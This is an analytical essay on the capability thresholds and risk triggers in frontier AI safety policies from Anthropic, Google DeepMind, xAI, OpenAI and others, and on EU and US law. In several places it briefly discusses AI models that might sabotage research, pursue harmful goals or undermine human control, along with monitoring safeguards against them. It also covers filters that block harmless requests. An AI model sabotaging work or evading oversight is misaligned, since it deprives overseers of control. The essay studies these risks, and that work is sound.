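Anthropic had problems applying the old standard to automated AI research. In March 2025 it had set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed this threshold, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main ways the model might do harm by pursuing goals of its own, and explaining what Anthropic had done about them.

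Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, didn't cross the threshold. But it admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like" and that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", a warning it had already given with Claude Opus 4.5.

Some subjectivity is hard to avoid. Test tasks have a clear end and a score, but a junior researcher also has to decide what to try next and notice when a month-old project has gone wrong. A model could pass every task and still be unable to do the job. So Anthropic also surveyed employees who used the model, and cited their answers in its first risk report, published that February.

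METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields without people.

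Anthropic probably reached the right answer on poor evidence, but a rule-out standard requires the company to demonstrate its answer. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.6 by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to publish such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. A report takes little effort, though, and this solution wouldn't work for a threshold that required the company to stop training.

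### What version 3 changed

On February 24, two weeks after that admission, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

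The difference is greatest for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer that reaches this threshold be able to argue that neither hackers backed by a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically, and report publicly on all of these.

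Anthropic's main reason is the danger of pausing alone. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also said it couldn't specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. So for future models, it dropped its lists of required controls and asked for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

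Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. For each kind of threat, it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then make a *risk-benefit determination*, explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and why. This is closer to the expected-cost rule than the old policy, which limited risk regardless of the benefits. But Anthropic doesn't have to quantify the risks or the benefits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, only if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

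Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

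Under version 3's conditions, doubt about competitors weakens the case for precaution, whereas in 2025 doubt about a model strengthened it. If Anthropic thought there was a 30 percent chance that a rival was close behind, it wouldn't have clear evidence that it was well ahead, so the first promise wouldn't apply. In April the company clarified that it might pause in other cases, but it didn't say which.

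### The current wording of the triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version in early November. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Key wording in version 3.4 | Change since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | None |
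| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Previously "significantly help threat actors" |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "plausible these AI systems could" carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | New name, same test |
| Automated AI research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or "observe or expect double the rate of progress" | Previously a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |

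None of these states a probability, and they call for different amounts of evidence. For sabotage, a "plausible" danger is enough. For automated research, Anthropic has to "determine" that its models could replace its researchers, or observe or expect the doubling.

Anthropic changed the novel-weapons threshold on May 26, two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5. The new wording is harder to meet in that a model must be able to replace a rare expert, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. But it also covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, which is easier to meet than the old requirement of damage "far beyond" that. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the danger better. Even so, it revised the threshold shortly before it had to apply it, as it had revised its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4.

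The AI research threshold has moved further. Version 3.0 dropped AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold that Anthropic had found hard to rule out. Anthropic must still argue, under the sabotage threshold, that its models won't pursue harmful goals, but the remaining research threshold is much higher. It requires a doubling of the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two years' gains into one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

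Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, since AI research doesn't speed up the growth in training hardware. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, and only labor speeds up, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. A threshold of doubled progress therefore gives little early warning. Anthropic wrote in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it hasn't added any.

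### "Low" and "very unlikely"

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives its headline ratings in words, not probabilities. The company rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

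Such words allow a wide range of estimates. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 75 percent. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail against it is 1 percent × 25 percent, or 1 in 400. Another reader might take the same words to mean 5 percent and 60 percent, and get 1 in 50. A regulator with a limit of 1 percent would accept the first figure and reject the second. The chance of a catastrophe is lower than either figure, because a misaligned model might never attempt one.

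Even without numbers, the report revealed problems that a capability threshold couldn't have caught. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some of Anthropic's biological safeguards had a gap from May 2025, when the company first deployed them, until April 2026. Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from known weapons because the safeguards had been less effective than it believed. The revision didn't depend on any new finding about the models' abilities.

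Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz concluded that he had been wrong to be skeptical of risk reports, because the company disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

Outside review adds some credibility, within limits Anthropic sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. The policy requires a full external review only when a risk report both covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. In other cases outside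 review is a goal, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review.

### The Mythos models and novel weapons

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone, with filters on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser filters, for vetted organizations. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, could help people with basic training make known weapons but fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, and wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that it held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

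Anthropic still kept broad biological safeguards on the public versions. When Fable 5 receives a question on a restricted topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this affects less than 5 percent of sessions across all restricted topics, and acknowledges that some of the blocked requests would be harmless. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such mistakes, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company can adjust a filter this way after release, which reduces the drawbacks of starting with a strict one.

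Formally declaring that the threshold had been crossed might have changed little. In that case, Anthropic plans to apply its existing level of protection to a wider range of biological uses, which it had already begun to do, and to share with policymakers the most worrying routes to a weapon. The much stronger security needed against well-funded attackers is only an industry-wide recommendation.

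The tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November, show how hard the judgment is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two demanding projects. One involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are a safer stand-in for dangerous viruses. Of the 16 participants on that project, 13 said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

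That is a large saving of time, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. To cross the threshold, a model must replace expert judgment, and these are failures of that judgment, so they support Anthropic's decision. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought there was only a small chance that this modest improvement had crossed the threshold. But he wanted to know what higher number would have counted as crossing, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden advance beforehand. Without such a number, a company can describe each new result as another modest improvement.

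### An unequal burden of proof

The novel-weapons threshold requires a model to supply the missing expertise for the whole process, from designing an agent to releasing it. Anthropic can argue that a model falls short by pointing to one step it can't do, but arguing that the model has crossed the threshold requires evidence about nearly every step, and ethics and law forbid testing some of them. Doubtful cases therefore tend to be judged "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

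Part of this asymmetry is justified. If a model really can't perform an essential step, and its users can't either, they won't get a weapon. The mistake is to treat a step that nobody has tested as one the model can't do. Suppose the process has six steps. Testers are 90 percent sure that the model can handle each of four steps but can't test the other two, which they put at 50 percent each. If the steps are independent, the probability that the model can do all six is:

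0.9⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 0.16

The model has probably not crossed the threshold, but the 16 percent chance that it has is far above the 2.9 percent trigger for filters and user vetting in the earlier example. The true chance may be higher, because a model that handles four difficult steps is more likely than average to handle the others.

A verdict of "not crossed" also leaves out partial help. A model that performs five of the six steps could let a team recruit one specialist instead of six. Because the model adds some risk before it can perform the sixth step, some precautions are justified before then.

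### Intermediate warning levels

One proposed remedy is to keep the high threshold but add warning levels below it, each tied to a bottleneck that testers can measure. They might measure how much time a model saves an expert team, or how often a person has to correct its work. The company would choose the levels and the precautions for each before seeing the results. Once a model reached a level, the company would have to explain why it shouldn't strengthen its safeguards, instead of waiting for someone to show that it should.

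For example, Anthropic could have decided in advance to require stricter vetting for biology once a model saved teams ten working days, and to improve its security once a team's report scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility. On the published figures, Opus 5.5 would have reached neither level, and Mythos 5.2 would have passed only the first. Anyone reading the results could have seen which precautions were due.

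These levels are a more detailed form of alert threshold, and they have similar weaknesses. Any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, and a team that saves ten days on an unworkable design is no closer to a weapon. Tests also go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

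That is a good reason not to let one test result halt a company's research, but a weaker reason not to let it trigger closer monitoring. Warning levels would also help outsiders notice when a company moved a threshold, since they could compare the new number with the old one.

### The AI research threshold, November 2026

The AI research threshold was the new policy's hardest test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. The August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. Both statements are accurate, but 1.97 is so close to 2 that a small measurement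 error could change whether the result falls below 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward "not crossed".

METR then spent the autumn examining the company's progress up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is symmetric in proportional terms, the median is √(1.3 × 3), or about 1.97, so the chance that the pace had at least doubled was close to 50 percent. A rule-out standard would easily have required precautions at that probability. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

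On November 9 Anthropic wrote that it didn't think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind events. In the original version of the filing, in October, Anthropic had warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred.

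But the two statements don't make clear what Anthropic must do now. Its promises about delay and external review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold, and Anthropic hasn't said that any existing model does. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers a model it will "imminently develop", but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

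Outsiders can't easily check the forecast, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable for this evidence, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR and Anthropic about AI R&D acceleration, the capability that could lead to all the others.

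### Discretion in place of a firm trigger

Critics of version 3 say that Anthropic gave up a rule that could bind it and now relies on its own judgment. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's threshold assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. The policy's history supports the complaint that it isn't firm. Anthropic reworded the AI research threshold in April and again in July, and it may never be able to confirm that the conditions for a mandatory delay have been met. But the old rule was also less firm than it looked, since Anthropic had kept Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level of protection despite some inconclusive results.

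The evidence for Anthropic's side is also mixed. Its claim that tests often can't settle the question is well supported, since METR spent months with unusual access and still couldn't say for certain whether the pace had doubled. But uncertain results are a problem for any policy, and under a rule-out standard a lab at least knows what to do about them. The claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe has much less support. OpenAI paused parts of its work for weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released a leading model in September, which suggests that a lab can pause briefly without falling behind, though nobody has tried a long pause.

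Anthropic soon showed that discretion can lead to costly precautions. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nothing in its published thresholds required this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the new measures, chief executive Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down and that legislation should limit how fast AI can improve itself.

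A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of the newest models. By itself, it does little about the danger behind the AI research threshold, because Anthropic can keep using unreleased models to build their successors. Reducing that danger would require a limit on development inside the company. Anthropic plans to set out a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the policy specifies a measured rate of progress at which the company will slow down, outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

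## Google DeepMind's alert levels and xAI's numerical limits

Google DeepMind and xAI, which makes the Grok models, have tried to be more specific than Anthropic and OpenAI about when they will act. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability. xAI published two numerical limits in August 2025 and dropped them ten months later.

### From alert to safety case

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect on April 17. It centers on capability thresholds that the company calls *critical capability levels*. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. The levels cover cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

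A model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition includes some of *q* as well as *p*, so two people who agree about a model's hacking skill could still disagree about whether it has reached the level.

The process has four steps:

1. **Testing.** Before the first release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each level. Later versions get another full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk.
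2. **Alert.** Each critical level has an alert threshold, which can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. **Response plan.** Experts inside the company, and outsiders if needed, judge how close the model is and how much risk it poses. The plan they inform usually consists of applying safeguards.
4. **Safety case.** If the model has reached the critical level, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and writes a safety case. A governance body inside the company has to accept the remaining risk before the public gets the model.

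Google DeepMind can also respond to an alert by moving the alert level, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense if the test was too easy, but a company in a hurry could use it to switch off an inconvenient alert. Google DeepMind can also adjust alert levels, or test more often, when progress is so fast that the "safety buffer" has become too small.

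If Google DeepMind concludes that a model hasn't reached any level, it treats the risk as acceptable. This is closer to a rule-in standard with early preparation than to a rule-out standard. Even after a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind can continue training and developing it if the model's weights are adequately secured. Safeguards against misuse are required only for release.

Version 3.1 also added *tracked capability levels*, at which a model could do significant but not severe harm. They resemble the intermediate levels proposed for Anthropic's biology threshold. Tracked levels mark a danger that is already present, unlike alert thresholds, which are meant to give early warning of a greater one. A model reaches one of the tracked levels if its stealth and situational awareness mean that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.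 The company must then assess the risk periodically and, if the risk is unacceptable without safeguards, add some, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that doesn't identify who makes the final decision.

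### Three Gemini models at the cyber alert

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it had two cyber levels, one for models that carry out attacks themselves and one for models that help human attackers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the model reached neither level but crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers. The tests included existing capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Google didn't withdraw the model, but said in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

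Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 also reached the alert level, but not the critical level. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

This history is weak evidence about how cautious the alert was. If an alert meant a 50 percent chance that the next major model would reach the critical level, the chance that two in a row would fall short is 25 percent. If it meant a 15 percent chance, that figure is 72 percent. The record is therefore nearly three times as likely under the lower figure. But it covers only two models, and the same company set the alert and judged whether each model had reached the level.

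The alerts weren't necessarily false alarms, either, since an alert meant only that a model might soon become dangerous. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had separate sections on testing safeguards against cyber misuse and on Fairwind, a trusted-access program.

Early warning matters even more for AI research. A model doesn't reach Google DeepMind's first level for this danger until it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates, so only an earlier alert could give the company time to prepare. The Gemini 4 Argon report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

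### The gap as a trigger probability

Google DeepMind doesn't attach a probability to its alerts, but the gap between an alert and the critical level implies one. Suppose the company measures some ability in points. The next assessment is three months away, and building safeguards would take another three months after that. Over those six months, the rise in scores follows a bell curve with an average of 20 points and a standard deviation of 10.

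A model that scores just below the alert threshold gets no response. If the alert is *G* points below the critical level, the chance that such a model, or its successor, becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready is the chance that scores rise by more than *G*:

| Gap between alert and critical level | Chance of reaching the critical level before safeguards are ready |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 84% |
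| 20 points | 50% |
| 30 points | 16% |
| 40 points | 2% |

A company that chooses a gap of 30 points accepts a chance of up to 16 percent that it will be caught unprepared. That chance is its trigger probability for starting work on safeguards, even if nobody there has calculated it. It refers to an ability that models may gain within six months, whereas those in earlier examples referred to abilities a model may already have.

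Faster progress requires a wider gap. If scores usually rose by 30 points in six months, with the same spread, a gap of 30 points would imply a trigger of 50 percent. Building safeguards in advance allows a narrower gap, because only the three months before the next test would then matter. Scores would usually rise by 10 points in that time, and a 30-point gap would imply a trigger of about 2 percent, again with the same spread. A company can therefore either set its alerts lower or build its safeguards sooner.

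The testing schedule matters for the same reason. Under the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The timing of full assessments now depends mainly on releases and on how much a model has changed, so the company has to allow for varying intervals between them.

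Poor tests can shrink the gap without anyone noticing. If testers miss 20 points of ability that a skilled attacker could draw out, a 30-point gap is really 10 points, and the trigger is a probability of 84 percent instead of 16. Google DeepMind tries to limit this by giving models tools and extra computing during tests. For AI research, it also looks at its own progress, reasoning that nobody else is likely to put significantly more effort into using its models for that purpose.

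Finally, starting work on safeguards early usually takes few resources, which argues for a low trigger and a wide gap. A trigger of 1.25 percent, the figure for filters in the earlier example, would need a gap of about 42 points here. But if the gap is so wide that every new model sets off the alert, staff may start treating it as routine. A company could avoid this with two alerts, a distant one for building filters and a nearer one for preparing to delay a release.

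### xAI's two limits

xAI introduced its limits in the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of August 2025 and kept them in that December's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). To release a model, the company required:

- "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", measured on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that it developed with SecureBio;
- "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

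xAI's new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, drops both limits, sets no other numerical limits, and doesn't mention MASK. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, compare the result with "risk tiers", and add a safety margin. It doesn't specify the tiers or the margin, although European rules, covered in the next section, call for companies to define such tiers.

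Both of the old limits were rates of behavior, although they looked like probabilities. xAI could measure the answer rate only after training its model to refuse and adding filters. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus might pass by refusing 96 percent of the restricted questions, while a model that knew nothing about virology might fail by answering all of them with harmless nonsense. The answer rate is therefore evidence about *e*, the share of harm that safeguards prevent, but provides little evidence about *p*. The dishonesty rate measures a tendency that might affect *q* if the danger is a model escaping human control.

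xAI did use tests of dangerous capabilities, including questions about practical virology and a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It planned to set limits on more tests, but the December version had only the original two.

Limits on behavior can still be useful, because refusal tests help show how well the safeguards work. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to trick it.

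### What a precise number can hide

A low average answer rate can hide a complete failure on the questions that matter most. Suppose a test has 1,000 restricted questions, 40 of them about getting around controls on laboratory supplies. A model that answers all 40 and refuses the rest has an answer rate of 4 percent. It passes, even though it answers every question in the test about one of the steps that xAI most wants to block.

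The choice of questions also affects the score. A model that answers 40 of 500 questions has a rate of 8 percent and fails. If the company adds 500 crude requests that any model would refuse, the rate falls to 4 percent and the model passes, with no change in its safeguards. The company could do this in good faith, since reasonable people can disagree about which questions belong in the test, and outsiders can't check the selection when the test is internal.

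The MASK limit was weaker still, since a model could lie under pressure 49 percent of the time and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon after the limits, adds that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This seems mostly right, because lying about a fact under pressure from a user doesn't necessarily mean that a model is plotting anything, and a model might never lie in such a test but still behave badly when it controls a computer.

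xAI also made an exception that its policy didn't allow. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, and argued that the model's MASK results raised no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the limit applied to every model. Coding is also an odd reason for an exemption from a safeguard against loss of control, because coding models often get direct access to computers.

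Critics could make that objection only because xAI had published a number. Removing that bad number made the 2026 policy less misleading but harder to enforce. xAI now decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and an outsider would struggle to show that any release had broken the policy.

In December 2025, xAI relied on basic refusals to guard against cyberattacks because outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic attacks. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift" in developing and carrying out attacks, and it described filters and monitoring as further safeguards. The added safeguards were a sensible response to greater danger, but neither version of the policy set a level of ability at which xAI had to add them.

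### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also define their thresholds in words instead of probabilities. In the policies that METR compared in late 2025, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would withhold it from release. "Uniquely" makes the first condition hard to meet, because a model that only matches available models might not count. Amazon set its threshold for weapons at expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably" make and use them. A model that helped one novice in ten to succeed would be extremely dangerous, but it might not meet that definition.

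Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes closer to the expected-cost rule. Microsoft considers the severity and likelihood of particular scenarios for each high-risk capability it tracks. It identifies the technical obstacles an attacker would face and uses an early assessment to rule out some scenarios. But these steps don't establish how likely a scenario must be before Microsoft acts.

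None of these three policies gives a trigger probability, and neither do the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the familiar reason for avoiding numerical risk limits, which is that future risks are hard to estimate.

The objection to relying on estimates of harm is fair, but a company could set a trigger based on the probability of the capability alone, without estimating how many people would misuse it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) separates preliminary warning signs from a confirmed finding that a model has crossed a threshold. A company could assign a probability to each stage, for instance by starting work on safeguards at 5 percent and withholding the model at 20 percent until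 the safeguards are ready.

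## What European and American law requires

Neither European nor American law sets the trigger probability that company policies leave out. European rules come closest, because a developer that follows them must judge a model's risks acceptable before going ahead with it, but the developer decides what "acceptable" means. California and New York require large developers to publish their safety rules. Three bills before the US Congress would let the federal government block a model.

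### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It gives little detail about what developers must do, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

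A company that signs promises to:

1. Write a framework that describes its risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
2. Identify the risks a model poses. Every company must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.
3. Test the model, work out scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.
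4. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if the answer is yes. Otherwise, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.
6. Send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision before putting the model on the market.

Risk tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", so they are capability thresholds, although a company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define another.

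The estimate of harm can be much vaguer. The code allows a company to give either a probability distribution or a rating without percentages, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".

The safety margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". In choosing it, the company must consider that the model may improve after testing, that testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. It should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

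Two companies could adopt the same limit and sign the same code but still have triggers ten times apart, because the margin each keeps below the limit can matter as much as the limit itself. In the earlier example of a regulator's limit on epidemic risk, the trigger probability was 21 percent. A company that wanted a threefold margin would aim for a third of the limit, which would lower its trigger to 7 percent. A tenfold margin would lower it to about 2 percent.

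The code's central promise is that a company will proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This resembles a rule-out standard, since a company that is in doubt about a model isn't entitled to carry on. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, which is something like an alert threshold. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed because there is too little scientific evidence.

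The company chooses the tiers, the criteria for accepting a risk and the margin, and then decides whether its own model passes. The AI Office checks the reasoning. It gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The report on each model must include a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These requirements make it harder to hide a careless decision, but they don't specify how much risk is too much.

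### OpenAI's version

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's policy, to comply with these rules. The document summarizes the company's European framework and serves as the framework California requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a separate policy that can go beyond the law.

| The code requires | OpenAI's text |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers of capability | Three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, all described in words |
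| An estimate of the probability and severity of harm | OpenAI makes these estimates for the same three risks, but the framework gives no probabilities |
| A safety margin | "Appropriate safety margins", with no size given |
| A halt if the risk is unacceptable | "The model is not deployed" unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough |

The second and third tiers for cyberattack and weapons closely follow the "High" and "Critical" levels of the *Preparedness Framework*. The third cyber tier is hard to measure because it repeats the undefined term "many" from the definition of "Critical".

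To show how it uses a safety margin, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". ChatGPT agent was one of these models. But OpenAI says it did this "out of an abundance of caution", and doesn't promise to do it again.

The public text also differs from the code on unacceptable risk. OpenAI rules out deployment without better safeguards, but it doesn't explicitly rule out further development, which the code also covers. When OpenAI paused some of Astra's training three months later, the relevant rules were in the *Preparedness Framework*.

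OpenAI also gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the code allows a company to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four compulsory ones, which include harmful manipulation. The fuller version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include the missing tiers.

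OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached "Critical", which has the same definition as the highest of its three cyber tiers. The code then required a fourth tier, less than four months after OpenAI had published the first three.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

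New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar definition. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, notes that both laws require the harm to come from a "single incident". This excludes damage that accumulates across separate incidents. If criminals used a model for 1,000 cyberattacks that each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. FPF found no such requirement in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from earlier in 2026.

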